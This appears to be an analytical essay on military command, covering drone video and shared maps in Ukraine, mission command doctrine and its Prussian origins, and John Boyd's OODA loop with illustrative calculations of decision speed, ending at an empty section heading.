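Drone video gives commanders in Ukraine the overhead view that helicopters gave commanders in Vietnam, but it covers many places at once and puts the commander at little risk. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a duty officer who watches 16 to 18 live broadcasts and helps the pilots. Tamar Jacoby, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, visited another command centre, about 15 miles from the front. Soldiers there searched the video for foxholes and waited for a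 chance to order a strike, while a separate screen showed the feeds combined into a moving map of both sides' positions. Ukrainian crews have also carried out whole attacks with drones and ground robots from dozens of miles away, with no soldiers of their own at the site.

The wider picture comes from Delta, Ukraine's digital battle map. It combines information from combat units, sensors, intelligence services, satellites and drones, according to *Russia's War in Ukraine* by the Estonian research centre ICDS. A commander no longer has to wait for each level to summarize the one below. The six vehicles behind the wood could appear on the brigade's screen while they were still there, and the brigade could fire at them.

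These command posts mostly direct drones. Evidence about how closely senior officers direct infantry comes from nine Ukrainian commanders, from company to brigade level, interviewed for Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine's fate hangs in the balance*. They described headquarters in charge of several brigades that kept count of individual lost positions, some held by only a few soldiers. When a unit reported losing a position, an order to retake it usually followed quickly. Anatolii Kozel, a former brigade commander, recalled orders to advance arriving every day. The nine were not a random sample, and several had quarrelled with their superiors, but they described similar problems in different brigades.

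It is less clear how often senior officers use live video to direct infantry. McDermott argues that a brigade commander who can watch what only a platoon leader could once see will be tempted to intervene. The US Army officer C. Wayne Culbreth makes a similar argument about new American systems in the Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*. A brigade staff of 150 people can watch a company's drones from a protected room and type instructions straight to its commander, who may be crouching over a tablet under artillery fire with two or three people to help. Both may see the same map, but the company commander lacks the time and staff to interpret it. Both writers are warning about what the technology makes easy, and neither measures how often it happens.

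### What the screen leaves out

A map symbol can show where a company is without showing whether its commander has slept in the past two days. McDermott adds that it may not show whether the company has lost its experienced sergeants or has enough jamming equipment to move safely. Headquarters needs to know these things before it gives the company another task, and it usually has to ask.

The information headquarters receives may be false. The Kyiv Independent reported that a company commander, call sign Veter, was ordered by his superiors to reinforce a position that four National Guardsmen were supposedly holding. His four soldiers found only two guardsmen there, one of them too badly wounded to walk. Russian artillery later destroyed the position, and all the soldiers there went missing, including Veter's brother. Veter said that with true information they might have planned the operation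 very differently.

Ruslan Mykula, a founder of DeepState, a public map of the front, said that officers conceal the loss of a position because they fear an order to retake it. When Bohdan Krotevych, then an officer in the Azov Brigade, tried to report a destroyed position, a senior officer told him to wait a day or more. The senior officer's sector had already reported 25 lost positions, while the neighbouring one had reported only 20. Ukraine's General Staff denied that it punishes commanders merely for losing ground, but said that it may investigate those who hide such losses.

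A false report can do more damage on a shared map, because every unit using it may act on the report. Near Ocheretyne in April 2024, troops of the 47th Brigade did not know that their neighbours had retreated, and the Russians broke through. A battalion commander in the brigade said that the neighbours had kept assuring them that all was well. Mykula said that soldiers had more than once learned of a neighbouring unit's movements from DeepState's map before their own command told them. Live video could expose some false reports, if a drone is overhead and somebody is watching the feed.

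Often nobody at headquarters will be watching the relevant part of the front. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships* puts a brigade's front in Ukraine at roughly 15 to 30 kilometres. If each drone showed a stretch 500 metres wide, 18 drones would cover 9 kilometres at most, and one officer would have to follow all 18. Both armies have also learned to hide from drones, and the video that Jacoby saw showed no soldiers, weapons or vehicles.

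Headquarters can also see a threat and be unable to stop it. Culbreth writes that in Pokrovsk in late 2025, Ukrainian defenders could watch Russian soldiers infiltrate block by block, but had too little infantry, and too little capacity to coordinate what they had, to respond in time.

### Jamming and deception

The enemy also disrupts the video and location data that headquarters receives. The Australian Army Research Centre describes radio jamming in Ukraine as continuous and interference with navigation as pervasive, though some frequencies always remain usable. Armies also jam their own equipment by accident. When jamming cuts the video link, the screen goes blank or freezes, so the operator knows that something is wrong. False navigation signals can be worse, because the video may stay clear while the drone reports the wrong location, and the map then shows a real vehicle in the wrong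 place. Some drones send video through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot block, but the cable limits their range and can snap.

A headquarters with a clear picture of the battlefield can still be deceived. A good decoy looks like a gun on video, and a real column of vehicles may be there only to draw attention from another. Russia's deception before the 2022 invasion helped to keep Ukrainian troops away from the main attack. More cameras make it harder to hide a large force, but the staff must still guess its purpose.

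CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in 2025 Russia's military began systematically collecting drone footage, flight data, strike results and the performance of individual pilots, partly to develop AI software. It has still not fully connected its command systems. The data could show which methods work, but if officers start to judge pilots by their recorded hits, pilots may choose targets that are easy to count, much as American units in Vietnam had reason to inflate the number of enemy dead.

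In Ukraine, video and shared maps have greatly reduced the reporting delays that sceptics of centralized planning complain about, at least where drones cover the area and the link holds. They have helped less with detecting hidden enemies, and less still with officers who are afraid to report bad news. When the link fails, a unit has to act on what it can see for itself, and it can do that well only if it already knows the purpose of the operation.

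## Mission command: orders that state the purpose and leave the method open

Under mission command, orders state the purpose of a task, so a unit that loses contact with headquarters still knows what its commander wanted. Under detailed command, the superior also specifies the method and timing.

### One order in two forms

A brigade will attack the town of Halden at 06:00 and wants to hold it by noon. An enemy battalion with armoured vehicles is waiting in the woods north of a canal and will probably drive south to reinforce the town. The brigade orders one of its battalions to keep that force north of the canal. The battalion commander orders C Company to cover Mill Bridge, one of the canal's vehicle crossings.

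In detailed form, the order to C Company's captain might read:

> C Company will leave the quarry at 04:30 and move along the eastern farm track, 1 Platoon leading. It will reach the south end of Mill Bridge by 05:45. 1 Platoon will dig in left of the road, 2 Platoon right of it and 3 Platoon around the mill. The anti-tank section will set up on the mill's upper floor and open fire when the first enemy vehicle is on the bridge. C Company will hold these positions until D Company relieves it.

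In mission form, it might read:

> The brigade will take Halden by noon. Until then, this battalion will keep the enemy in the northern woods from crossing the canal. C Company will block Mill Bridge from 05:45, to stop enemy vehicles reaching Halden from the north-west. Stay south of the canal, because our artillery will be firing north of it. Stay west of the church road, where B Company takes over. You have the anti-tank section and a truckload of mines. Bring me your plan at 22:00.

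The mission order is about as long as the detailed one. It omits the route, the order of march and each platoon's position, and instead includes what the captain could not work out for herself.

Its first two sentences give the intent of the two commanders above her. The U.S. Army wants each commander's intent to fit within that of the commander two levels up and to be easy for soldiers two levels down to remember. It warns that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The third sentence gives the company's task and the reason for it. American officers are supposed to state the who, what, when, where and why of every task, with the most emphasis on the why.

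The two instructions about where to stay are limits that protect the company from its own side's shells and keep it out of B Company's way. The anti-tank section and the mines are its resources. Without them, the captain might have the means for only one method, and the freedom to choose would be of little use.

The captain then makes her own plan. She might mine the road south of the bridge and keep two platoons back in an orchard. When she explains this at 22:00, the battalion commander can check that she has understood him and tell her anything she doesn't know, for example that the brigade's ambulances need that road. He should not change the plan merely because he would have done it differently.

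The U.S. Army's model for this check is an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies, asked William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant declined to give him a plan of campaign and left him "free to execute it" in his own way, but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April, restating the task and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant had not spelled this out in the passage the Army quotes, so the reply showed that Sherman understood the purpose of the task.

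### The bridge is destroyed

During the night, friendly aircraft bomb Mill Bridge and nobody tells the battalion. At 05:30, C Company's leading platoon finds the bridge lying in the canal.

Under the detailed order, the captain can still do almost everything she was told. She digs in, puts the anti-tank section in the mill and reports by radio. The battalion staff must then choose a new position and write new instructions for each platoon. If that takes an hour, the company starts to move at 06:30. If the radio fails, the company may spend the morning guarding a gap in the road while the enemy drives to a farm bridge two kilometres to the west.

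A sensible captain might move without orders, but she would have to guess where, because the detailed order does not include the battalion's reason for wanting Mill Bridge. She should look for another crossing in either case, but she should keep it open if the brigade's own tanks were to cross later and close it if the battalion wanted to stop the enemy.

She knows from the mission order that the aim is to stop enemy vehicles. The farm bridge is the next place they could cross, and it lies within her limits. She leaves six soldiers at the ruined bridge in case infantry try to climb over it, and takes everyone else west with the mines. She also reports what she is about to do. The U.S. Army encourages subordinates to announce what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander forbids it. By 06:15 the company is mining the approach to the farm bridge, and nobody at battalion headquarters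 has had to plan the move.

Knowing the brigade's intent helps when things have gone worse than planned. Suppose the captain finds fresh tank tracks on the south bank, because some of the enemy crossed before the bombs fell. The battalion's aim of keeping the enemy north of the canal has already partly failed. But she knows that the brigade wants Halden and that these vehicles will matter most if they reach the town, so she can send a platoon to block the road into it. If she had known only her battalion's aim, she might have kept her whole company watching the canal.

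Her initiative could also end badly. The brigade may have ordered its artillery to destroy the farm bridge at 06:30. If her report doesn't get through, the battalion commander can't warn her or stop the guns, and the shells will land on her company. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) identifies friendly fire as a risk when units act on their own without a full picture of the situation. Planning and rehearsing joint actions beforehand reduces that risk but takes a lot of staff time. The limits in a mission order also help reduce it, but a commander can set them only for dangers he has foreseen.

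### When a subordinate should depart from an order

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they see that the orders no longer suit the situation, and then requires them to use their initiative. They should consider whether acting will further the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. They should call the commander first if there is time, but act if they cannot reach the commander or an opportunity is about to pass. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent.

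The German test is narrower. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, describes it from the viewpoint of a serving German officer. A subordinate may choose the method freely at any time, but may change the mission only after a "fundamental change of situation", meaning that the commander would not have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. The subordinate must also have no time or no means to get a new decision, and must report the change as soon as possible. C Company's captain passes the test because her commander would not have sent a company to block a bridge that was already gone. She would fail it if rain had merely turned the farm track to mud, because the battalion commander would still want Mill Bridge blocked.

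Sonnenberger thinks the same reasoning sometimes justifies going outside the superior's intent. An opportunity may appear that the superior never imagined, or an attack may threaten to destroy a unit for a gain too small to justify the loss. German doctrine doesn't spell out this last case, and he presents it as a logical extension of the rule.

His historical cases also suggest that people judge such departures by whether they worked. Judging by results gives officers a reason to obey bad orders, since obedience is easier to defend, and it may teach lucky officers to take reckless risks. Sonnenberger wants armies to settle in advance how much initiative they will accept. Clear criteria would help, but the captain at the canal would still have to judge quickly, with partial information, whether they applied.

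### How much a commander can attend to

Mission command also demands less of the commander's attention. The U.S. Marine Corps estimates that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinates. Commanders who use detailed command usually manage fewer, because they must follow each subordinate's work closely.

The effect on an army's structure can be large. If each commander can handle seven subordinates, 49 platoons need eight headquarters in two layers, but if each can handle only three, they need 26 headquarters in four layers. Every extra layer delays reports and removes detail from them, as happened to the lieutenant's sighting of six vehicles behind the wood. Detailed command therefore tends to slow down the information it depends on. A machine that could follow all 49 platoons at once would avoid this particular problem.

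In a passage that the U.S. Army quotes, Moltke called the advantage of a commander's constant personal intervention "largely illusory". He argued that a commander who intervenes this way takes over work that belongs to others, makes them less effective, and adds to his own work until he can no longer do all of it.

### The Prussian origins

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806, which its manual misdates to 1809. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article by the historian David Stahel in the Australian Army Journal, gives a later starting point and a much less orderly history. It draws mainly on books by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg, neither of which has appeared in English.

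*Auftrag* means a task together with its purpose. The *Taktik* in *Auftragstaktik* is misleading, because the term refers to a method of leadership that its supporters meant for whole campaigns as well as small fights. Leistenschneider begins his account of it in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and put Albrecht von Roon, a relatively junior general with a scholarly bent, in charge of reorganizing the army. Leistenschneider does not think the method grew naturally out of Prussian tradition or came directly from the reforms after Jena.

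On 16 December 1858 William issued a cabinet order that officers later called the "Magna Charta of Independence". In it he told generals to oppose superiors who intervened too early in their subordinates' work. He argued that such interference spoiled the subordinates' enjoyment of the service and kept them from learning to act independently. It also harmed the superiors, who kept doing their previous jobs instead of preparing for higher ones. William's arguments were about training and morale, whereas modern armies mostly defend mission command by citing uncertainty and speed.

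Prince Friedrich Karl, a former pupil of Roon's, applied the order in the corps he commanded. In an essay on the Prussian officer, he boasted that Prussians could not bear the rules and schemes that bound officers in Russia, Austria and England. He also told of a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Stahel warns against taking this too literally. The new freedom was radical compared with the very rigid system before it, but officers' training, traditions and closed social world still largely determined what they would consider doing.

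The change was timely because breech-loading rifles were so deadly that infantry could no longer fight in dense columns under a senior officer's eye. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, young Prussian officers often went to help neighbouring units without waiting for orders, and several times made up for their superiors' mistakes. But practice varied between commanders, and some senior officers suppressed attempts at initiative. In August 1870, on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte, General August von Goeben wrote that he still had to keep telling his subordinate generals to act independently.

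Moltke wanted senior commanders to have more freedom than junior ones. Czeglédi (2018) explains in *Moltke's Legacy (The Origin of Mission Command)* that Moltke distinguished general directives, which left senior commanders to plan for themselves, from definite orders, which fixed time, place and coordination. Below the corps, a force of tens of thousands, he wanted simple, definite orders. He also sent trusted young staff officers to the front to report directly to headquarters, so he could delegate decisions and still get his own information about the battle.

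### The dispute with the "normal-tacticians"

The debate continued after the victory. The normal-tacticians, including the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding rules for formations and fire, with room for individual judgment only within those rules. An infantry attack had become very complicated, and it depended on directing enough soldiers and fire against the same place. They could not see how an army would manage this if officers all along the line decided for themselves. One of them argued that even excellent generals and well-trained subordinates would achieve little unless the whole army had practised the same forms.

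Stahel considers this worry reasonable. Both sides thought a compromise unworkable, although the army was in practice using one while they argued. The field manual of 1888 clearly favoured independence. The army also began to tackle hazing in its cadet schools, a change that the historian Jörg Muth connects with the need for officers who could think for themselves. The argument continued until German officers had closely studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the drill regulations of 1906 confirmed the decision in favour of independence.

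Stahel finds the term *Auftragstaktik* in military publications from the 1890s, alongside rivals such as *Auftragsverfahren*, while Sonnenberger dates it from 1906. On either account, officers began using it some twenty years or more after the victories it supposedly explains. The generals Wilhelm von Blume and Sigismund von Schlichting supported the practice but warned against treating subordinates' independence as an absolute law, because some situations required a commander to restrict it.

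It is still uncertain how far the army followed the 1906 regulations in the First World War. Stahel cites a study by Tony Cowan suggesting that trench warfare on the Western Front reduced the use of Auftragstaktik from 1917.

### What German commanders did in the Second World War

The best-known stories about Auftragstaktik come from the Second World War. Czeglédi repeats one about Kurt Zeitzler, then chief of staff of a German armoured group. As the attack on France began, Zeitzler told the group's subordinate commanders that he expected their divisions to get completely across the river Meuse, and that he did not care how they did it. If he said this, he gave senior officers a great deal of freedom, but the story does not show how much freedom lieutenants had.

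Sigg examined what German commanders did between the wars of unification and 1945, with a detailed study of three divisions in the Second World War. According to Stahel, Sigg found that officers at the top and bottom of the army behaved very differently. At the lower tactical levels, officers seldom acted without first consulting a superior. They acted on their own mainly when something unforeseen happened.

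Sigg gives two reasons why German subordinates had less need to decide things alone. Radio let superiors speak to them during a fight, and German commanders made a point of leading from the front. A regimental commander who was close to the fighting and had a working radio could supervise his battalions closely. In a 1944 document, the head of training for a reserve army gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%."

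Those percentages look like a rule of thumb rather than a count of real decisions. The three divisions were also mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943. Troops holding a line beside their neighbours have fewer chances to improvise than troops pursuing a beaten enemy, so Sigg's cases may understate the independence of junior officers in 1940. A freedom that officers rarely use can still be valuable. C Company might follow its orders exactly for nineteen days and depart from them on the twentieth because the bridge is down.

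The findings still undermine the legend, and they also bear on the sceptic's case against central direction. Between the wars, German officers argued about whether radio, by reducing friction between levels of command, also reduced the need for independence. The divisions Sigg studied suggest that in practice it did. The nineteenth-century case for delegation rested partly on slow communications, and when communications improved, the army best known for delegating supervised its junior officers more closely. However, Sigg's evidence shows how commanders behaved, not which method won more battles, and they may have supervised closely simply because better communications allowed it.

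Sigg found that higher-level commanders insisted on their freedom even when it contradicted the intent of their orders. He puts this down to ambition, rivalry, resentment of superiors, and a tendency to exaggerate the importance of their own situation and what an attack could achieve. Some generals justified doing what they liked by saying they were following their orders "to destroy the enemy". Nearly any attack fits that description, so an intent worded so broadly sets almost no limit. The normal-tacticians had feared something similar.

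Sigg suspected a special "cavalry" or "tank mentality" among these officers. Stahel, author of a book on four German armoured commanders, thinks this is broadly right but incomplete, because many more of the army's generals came from the infantry and artillery. He sees an aggressive culture throughout the army, though stronger in some branches than others. The armoured commanders also competed with one another for scarce resources and criticized their rivals in reports to higher headquarters. A general may sincerely believe that the whole army gains when his corps gets the fuel, and nobody at his level can see enough to correct him.

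German officers also died in large numbers. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers. Sigg connects such losses with Auftragstaktik, because spreading responsibility downwards exposed more officers to danger, but he cannot separate this effect from the effects of leading from the front and accepting high risks. In a long war the losses undermined the method, since it relies on experienced officers whom an army cannot replace quickly. A small intelligence staff or a single machine at headquarters would be less exposed to danger, though losing it could affect every unit at once.

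### Shared training, trust and tolerance of error

Independent decisions fit together only if the people making them think in similar ways. The U.S. Marine Corps calls this implicit communication: people with shared experience can cooperate while saying very little. If B Company's commander has trained with C Company's captain for a year, he can guess where she will go when Mill Bridge falls, and can watch the ground she has left. The closed world of the Prussian officers probably helped them in this respect, since they had attended the same schools and absorbed the same habits, and so could act separately but in similar ways. A force assembled in a hurry from several countries lacks this advantage. The U.S. Army admits that when units change hands quickly in a large war, commanders must assume that people they do not know are basically competent. It relies on common doctrine and schooling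 to make that assumption reasonable.

Mission command requires commanders and subordinates to trust each other. Commanders delegate more to subordinates who have shown good judgment, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to support them afterwards. Since mistakes are inevitable, the U.S. Army tells commanders to accept honest ones during training, where they do little harm. The German army went further and rated passivity as a worse fault than a wrong action. The Marine Corps observes that organizations full of distrust tend towards detailed command. Distrust also makes the reports on which detailed command depends less reliable, as when Ukrainian officers hid lost positions for fear of an order to retake them.

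The U.S. Army illustrates initiative with the airborne landing in Sicily on the night of 9–10 July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set ambushes and attacked whatever positions they found, instead of hiding or spending hours trying to regroup. Some German reports exaggerated their strength as much as tenfold. The Army took this account from an article about how the paratroopers became "airborne legends", so it may be flattering. But no headquarters could direct the scattered groups, and they could do useful work because they knew that their task was to keep the enemy away from the landing beaches. Some of the effect was luck, since nobody had planned to confuse the Germans by scattering the force.

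Similar behaviour would have been a serious mistake in an operation that depended on exact timing. If the engineers at the brigade's river crossing had left to attack a nearby gun position, the second battalion would have had no bridge.

### The doctrine now in force

The U.S. Army had the idea in print by 1905, when its regulations told commanders that an order should contain everything the subordinate lacked the authority to decide himself, and nothing more. The regulations advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change on the way. Like the Prussian practice, that advice was partly a response to slow communications.

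The Army's present manual dates from July 2019, and *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) still quotes it as current doctrine. The Marine Corps still lists its own manual, *MCDP 6* (1996), as current. NATO's *AJP-01*, from which the rest of the alliance's doctrine derives, names mission command as one of its basic tenets. NATO published a new edition of its guidance on conducting operations in August 2025.

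| Organization | Date of doctrine | Main principles | When commanders may control more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army | July 2019 | Competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative, risk acceptance | When several units must act together in a short time, or when risk is high and training or trust is low |
| U.S. Marine Corps | October 1996 | Brief orders, decisions at low levels, cooperation between units, implicit communication | For specific tasks of a procedural or technical kind |
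| NATO | August 2025 | Central planning with decentralized execution, clear intent, trust, enough resources, acceptance of mistakes | When the mission or the subordinates' experience and ability require it |

The Marine Corps is the most openly opposed to detailed command. It accepts that no commander relies wholly on one method, but does not consider the two equally good. In its view, detailed command works badly when situations change quickly or when the enemy cuts the link between headquarters and the front. NATO explicitly combines central planning with decentralized execution, so a commander can practise mission command while one headquarters writes the overall plan. The doctrine discourages that headquarters from also making decisions best left to people nearer the fighting.

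### Whether armies follow their own doctrine

The U.S. Army rewrote its manual in 2019 partly because its officers no longer agreed on what mission command meant. Since 2012 the Army had used the term for a philosophy, a group of staff activities and the equipment that supported them. The term had largely replaced "command and control", and different generations of leaders expected different things from it. The new manual reserved "mission command" for the approach to command. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* explains that the Army renamed the staff activities "command and control" to match the doctrine of the other American services and of allies. It gave the equipment the same name to match its own strategy for modernizing its networks.

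Many soldiers also doubted that their superiors meant what they said about mission command, a problem that a clearer definition could not fix. General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, said that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere". According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, which reported his remarks, senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. A captain whose calendar is full of compulsory courses makes few decisions of her own, so her commander has little opportunity to judge how well she makes them.

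Student research projects at the U.S. Army War College similarly identified overly bureaucratic procedures in garrison (on bases at home) as one obstacle to mission command, according to War Room, the college's online journal. Townsend and two fellow officers wrote in April 2019 that garrison bureaucracy was often at odds with the Army's doctrine. In July they urged leaders to practise mission command every day, at home as well as on operations.

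This evidence is weak. It consists of officers' judgments and student papers, and Townsend was arguing for a new manual when he spoke. It also concerns American bases more than combat. But the Army maintains that units must practise mission command in garrison and training if they are to use it under fire. If that is true, its generals were describing a real weakness. Accounts from Ukraine, where brigade and battalion officers complained of constant orders about single positions, suggest that the habit of close control can also survive in a major war.

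Better information may make that habit harder to break. Matei and Reed favour using AI to send commanders richer data and units in the field only what they need, but warn that such a clear view of the battlefield can tempt senior leaders to "hover over every tactical decision".

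## The OODA loop and the speed of decision

A subordinate who knows the purpose of an operation can act faster, without waiting for an answer from above. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, built a general theory of conflict around that advantage. He retired from the U.S. Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and presented the theory in briefings for the next two decades, but published almost nothing. His main briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours.

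Air University Press published Boyd's slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Transcripts of his talks appear in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025). Frans Osinga, a former Dutch fighter pilot who wrote his doctoral thesis on Boyd (*Science, Strategy and War*, 2005), wrote its long introduction. Both books are sympathetic to Boyd, who remains controversial. The historian Michael Hankins (2018) writes that American air force officers either love him or hate him.

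### From air combat to war in general

"Patterns of Conflict" starts with a duel between two aircraft. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly. If an attacker is close behind, its pilot can slow abruptly into a hard turn, so that the attacker flies past and becomes the target. Boyd called these sudden changes "fast transients", and a high top speed does not help much with them.

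Osinga traces the idea to a competition in which the prototype of the F-16 beat its rival easily, although Boyd's calculations of the two aircraft's energy had predicted a close contest. Boyd concluded that the F-16 won because it could switch between manoeuvres faster.

Boyd then applied the idea to all fighting. He argued that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop. For example, a pilot starts to respond to an opponent's left turn, but the opponent is already turning right. After a few rounds the pilot's mental picture no longer matches what is happening, and he starts to overreact or underreact. Boyd argued that this confusion matters more than the seconds gained.

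### The Korean claim

One of Boyd's examples is the fighting between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters over Korea from 1951 to 1953. Brown and Osinga report that Boyd attributed the American success to good training, a cockpit with a better view, and an aircraft that could change its attitude more quickly. The better view helped pilots observe sooner, and the faster changes in attitude helped them act sooner.

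The traditional measure of that success is ten MiGs shot down for every American fighter lost. Grant Hammond repeats this figure in his introduction to the 2018 edition of Boyd's slides, which he edited. The figure is based on American pilots' claims, and later researchers who compared such claims with Soviet records have generally arrived at lower ratios.

Even an exact ratio could not show how much the faster transitions contributed, because the two sides' pilots differed as well as their aircraft. Hammond adds that the American ratio against MiGs fell to nearly one to one in Vietnam, where American air-to-air missiles performed much worse than promised. By then the aircraft, weapons and opponents had all changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quick manoeuvre either. The Korean case illustrates Boyd's idea but is weak evidence for applying it to armies.

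### The four parts and the shortcut between them

Most people know the OODA loop as a circle of four steps that each side tries to complete first. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted this version, promising that U.S. forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance". Boyd never drew the circle, but he is partly responsible for it. As late as 1989 he was still describing the loop as four steps in a row, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a page on Slightly East of New, a website about his work.

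Boyd drew a fuller diagram in 1995 for his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing". Air University's *Errata* reproduces it with all its labels. The example of the captain who found Mill Bridge lying in the canal can help explain the labels.

- **Observation** takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the results of earlier actions. The captain sees that the bridge is down.
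- **Orientation** gives the information a meaning. Boyd's ingredients for it are cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. The captain knows that her task is to stop vehicles, so the ruined bridge makes her think of the farm bridge to the west.
- **Decision** carries the label "hypothesis". The captain supposes that the enemy will try the farm bridge next.
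- **Action** carries the label "test". She moves there, and what she finds becomes a new observation.

The diagram also has two arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control", which start at orientation and bypass decision. One leads straight to action. Soldiers who come under fire drop to the ground and shoot back without comparing alternatives, because training has already connected the situation to the response. A well-trained unit can therefore handle many events without deciding separately on each, and saves deliberate choices for events its training did not cover.

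The other arrow leads back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look. This saves time when their beliefs are right, but if those beliefs are wrong, people may notice only what confirms them, a failure that Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* calls "incestuous amplification". A general who is sure the enemy is retreating may take empty trenches as proof, even though the enemy has left them to attack somewhere else. Going round the loop faster would only make this general repeat the mistake sooner.

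Boyd therefore called orientation the *Schwerpunkt* of the loop, the German word for the focus of main effort. In a slide reproduced by Slightly East of New (2026), he wrote that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act, and that each pass through the loop shapes later orientation. Chet Richards, who helped with some drafts of the diagram, argues in *Boyd's OODA "Loop"* (2022) that the loop is a way of linking decisions, conscious or not, to actions while continuing to experiment and learn, rather than a model of decision-making.

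A headquarters with excellent sensors can still fail at orientation, as Russia's planners did in 2022 when they left their assumptions about Ukraine untested.

### Fast loops inside slow ones

Boyd wondered how German armoured forces in the Second World War could move so quickly and change direction so often without losing cohesion. He answered that every level of command, from the platoon to the theatre of war, has its own loop. Higher levels take longer to complete theirs because they have more events to consider. Lower levels should work at their own faster rhythm within the slower, larger pattern set from above.

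Suppose a platoon needs ten minutes to complete its OODA loop and a division needs six hours. A platoon that decides for itself can respond 36 times while the division responds once. If it needs the division's approval for every change, it can respond only once in that time. Boyd thought rigid central control slowed the whole army to the pace of its slowest level.

But 36 separate responses could also make the division lose cohesion. Boyd relied partly on mission orders to prevent this. He described the mission as a contract that the subordinate may object to before accepting if the task looks impossible or the resources too small. Boyd also saw that a contract between one superior and one subordinate does not coordinate the subordinate with his neighbours.

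Boyd filled the gap with the *Schwerpunkt*, in its ordinary military sense of the main effort. If everyone knows which attack is the main effort, an artillery battery that receives two calls for help knows which to answer first, and a neighbouring battalion knows whom to support. The commander can redirect all of them by moving the main effort. Like the U.S. Marine Corps, Boyd also counted on shared training. He thought German command worked well because officers could leave so much unsaid.

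This is an argument against making every decision at the centre. Boyd wanted "true decentralization of tactical command within centralized strategic guidance", so the centre still had to choose the overall aim, place the main effort and allocate the reserves.

Boyd was much more hostile to central control through technology. His briefing "Organic Design for Command and Control" begins with American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and Desert One, the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. He complained that the official remedy was always more sensors, computers and satellites, all connected to "one giant fully informed, fully capable" system. He wanted to start instead with the understanding people share without putting it into words.

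Boyd's historical evidence does not fit his theory neatly. His list of fast armoured campaigns includes German victories in Poland and France, but also German failures in Russia, North Africa and the Ardennes. He explained that a force that must keep shifting its strength struggles to stay both fast and coordinated. His list of successes also includes the Soviet campaign in Manchuria in 1945, fought by an army with a reputation for close control from above. Decentralized command therefore did not guarantee success, and apparently was not always necessary for it.

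He also relied on German generals for much of his account of German practice. Given Sigg's findings, he may have been describing what those generals admired more than what their lieutenants usually did.

### How much a delay costs

A faster loop helps when information goes out of date quickly. Suppose half of the information about a battle goes out of date every three hours, so that the share still current after *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/3. If a headquarters takes six hours to collect reports, decide and get its orders carried out, 0.5², or 25 percent, of its information is still current. If a local commander takes one hour, about 79 percent is still current.

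In a siege or a quiet sector, the situation changes more slowly. If half of the information goes out of date every three days, a headquarters on the six-hour cycle acts on information that is 94 percent current, and one on the one-hour cycle acts on information that is 99 percent current. The slower headquarters loses only five percentage points and gains five hours to check reports and compare plans.

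Suppose also that people interpret their current information correctly 60 percent of the time when they have one hour and 90 percent when they have six. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough measure of how much usable knowledge the action is based on.

| Half the information is out of date after | Length of decision cycle | Still current | Interpreted correctly | Current and interpreted correctly |
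|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 hours | 6 hours | 25% | 90% | 23% |
| 3 days | 1 hour | 99% | 60% | 59% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 94% | 90% | 85% |

The hurried decision is better in the fast battle but worse in the slow one. With these figures, the two decisions are equally good when half of the information goes out of date in about eight and a half hours. Figures for a real battle would be hard to find, but the same trade-off between fresh information and careful thought would apply.

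The local commander does not always have the shorter cycle. A brigade that watches live video and sends orders directly might act within 20 minutes, on information that is 93 percent current, while a battalion commander under fire takes an hour. The brigade's information would be fresher but might be less complete. If the brigade can observe 70 percent of what matters and the battalion commander 95 percent, the brigade acts on about 65 percent of the relevant facts and the battalion on about 75 percent. To match the battalion, the brigade would have to observe a little over 81 percent. Better cameras could achieve that in open country, but they probably could not show what is happening inside buildings or what soldiers are thinking.

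Faster planning removes only part of the delay. If the six-hour cycle consists of two hours for reports to arrive, three for planning and one for orders to take effect, instant planning by a machine would shorten it to three hours. The information would then be 50 percent current, twice as good as before but well short of the local commander's 79 percent. To improve further, the centre would also have to speed up its reports and orders.

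### Both sides are late

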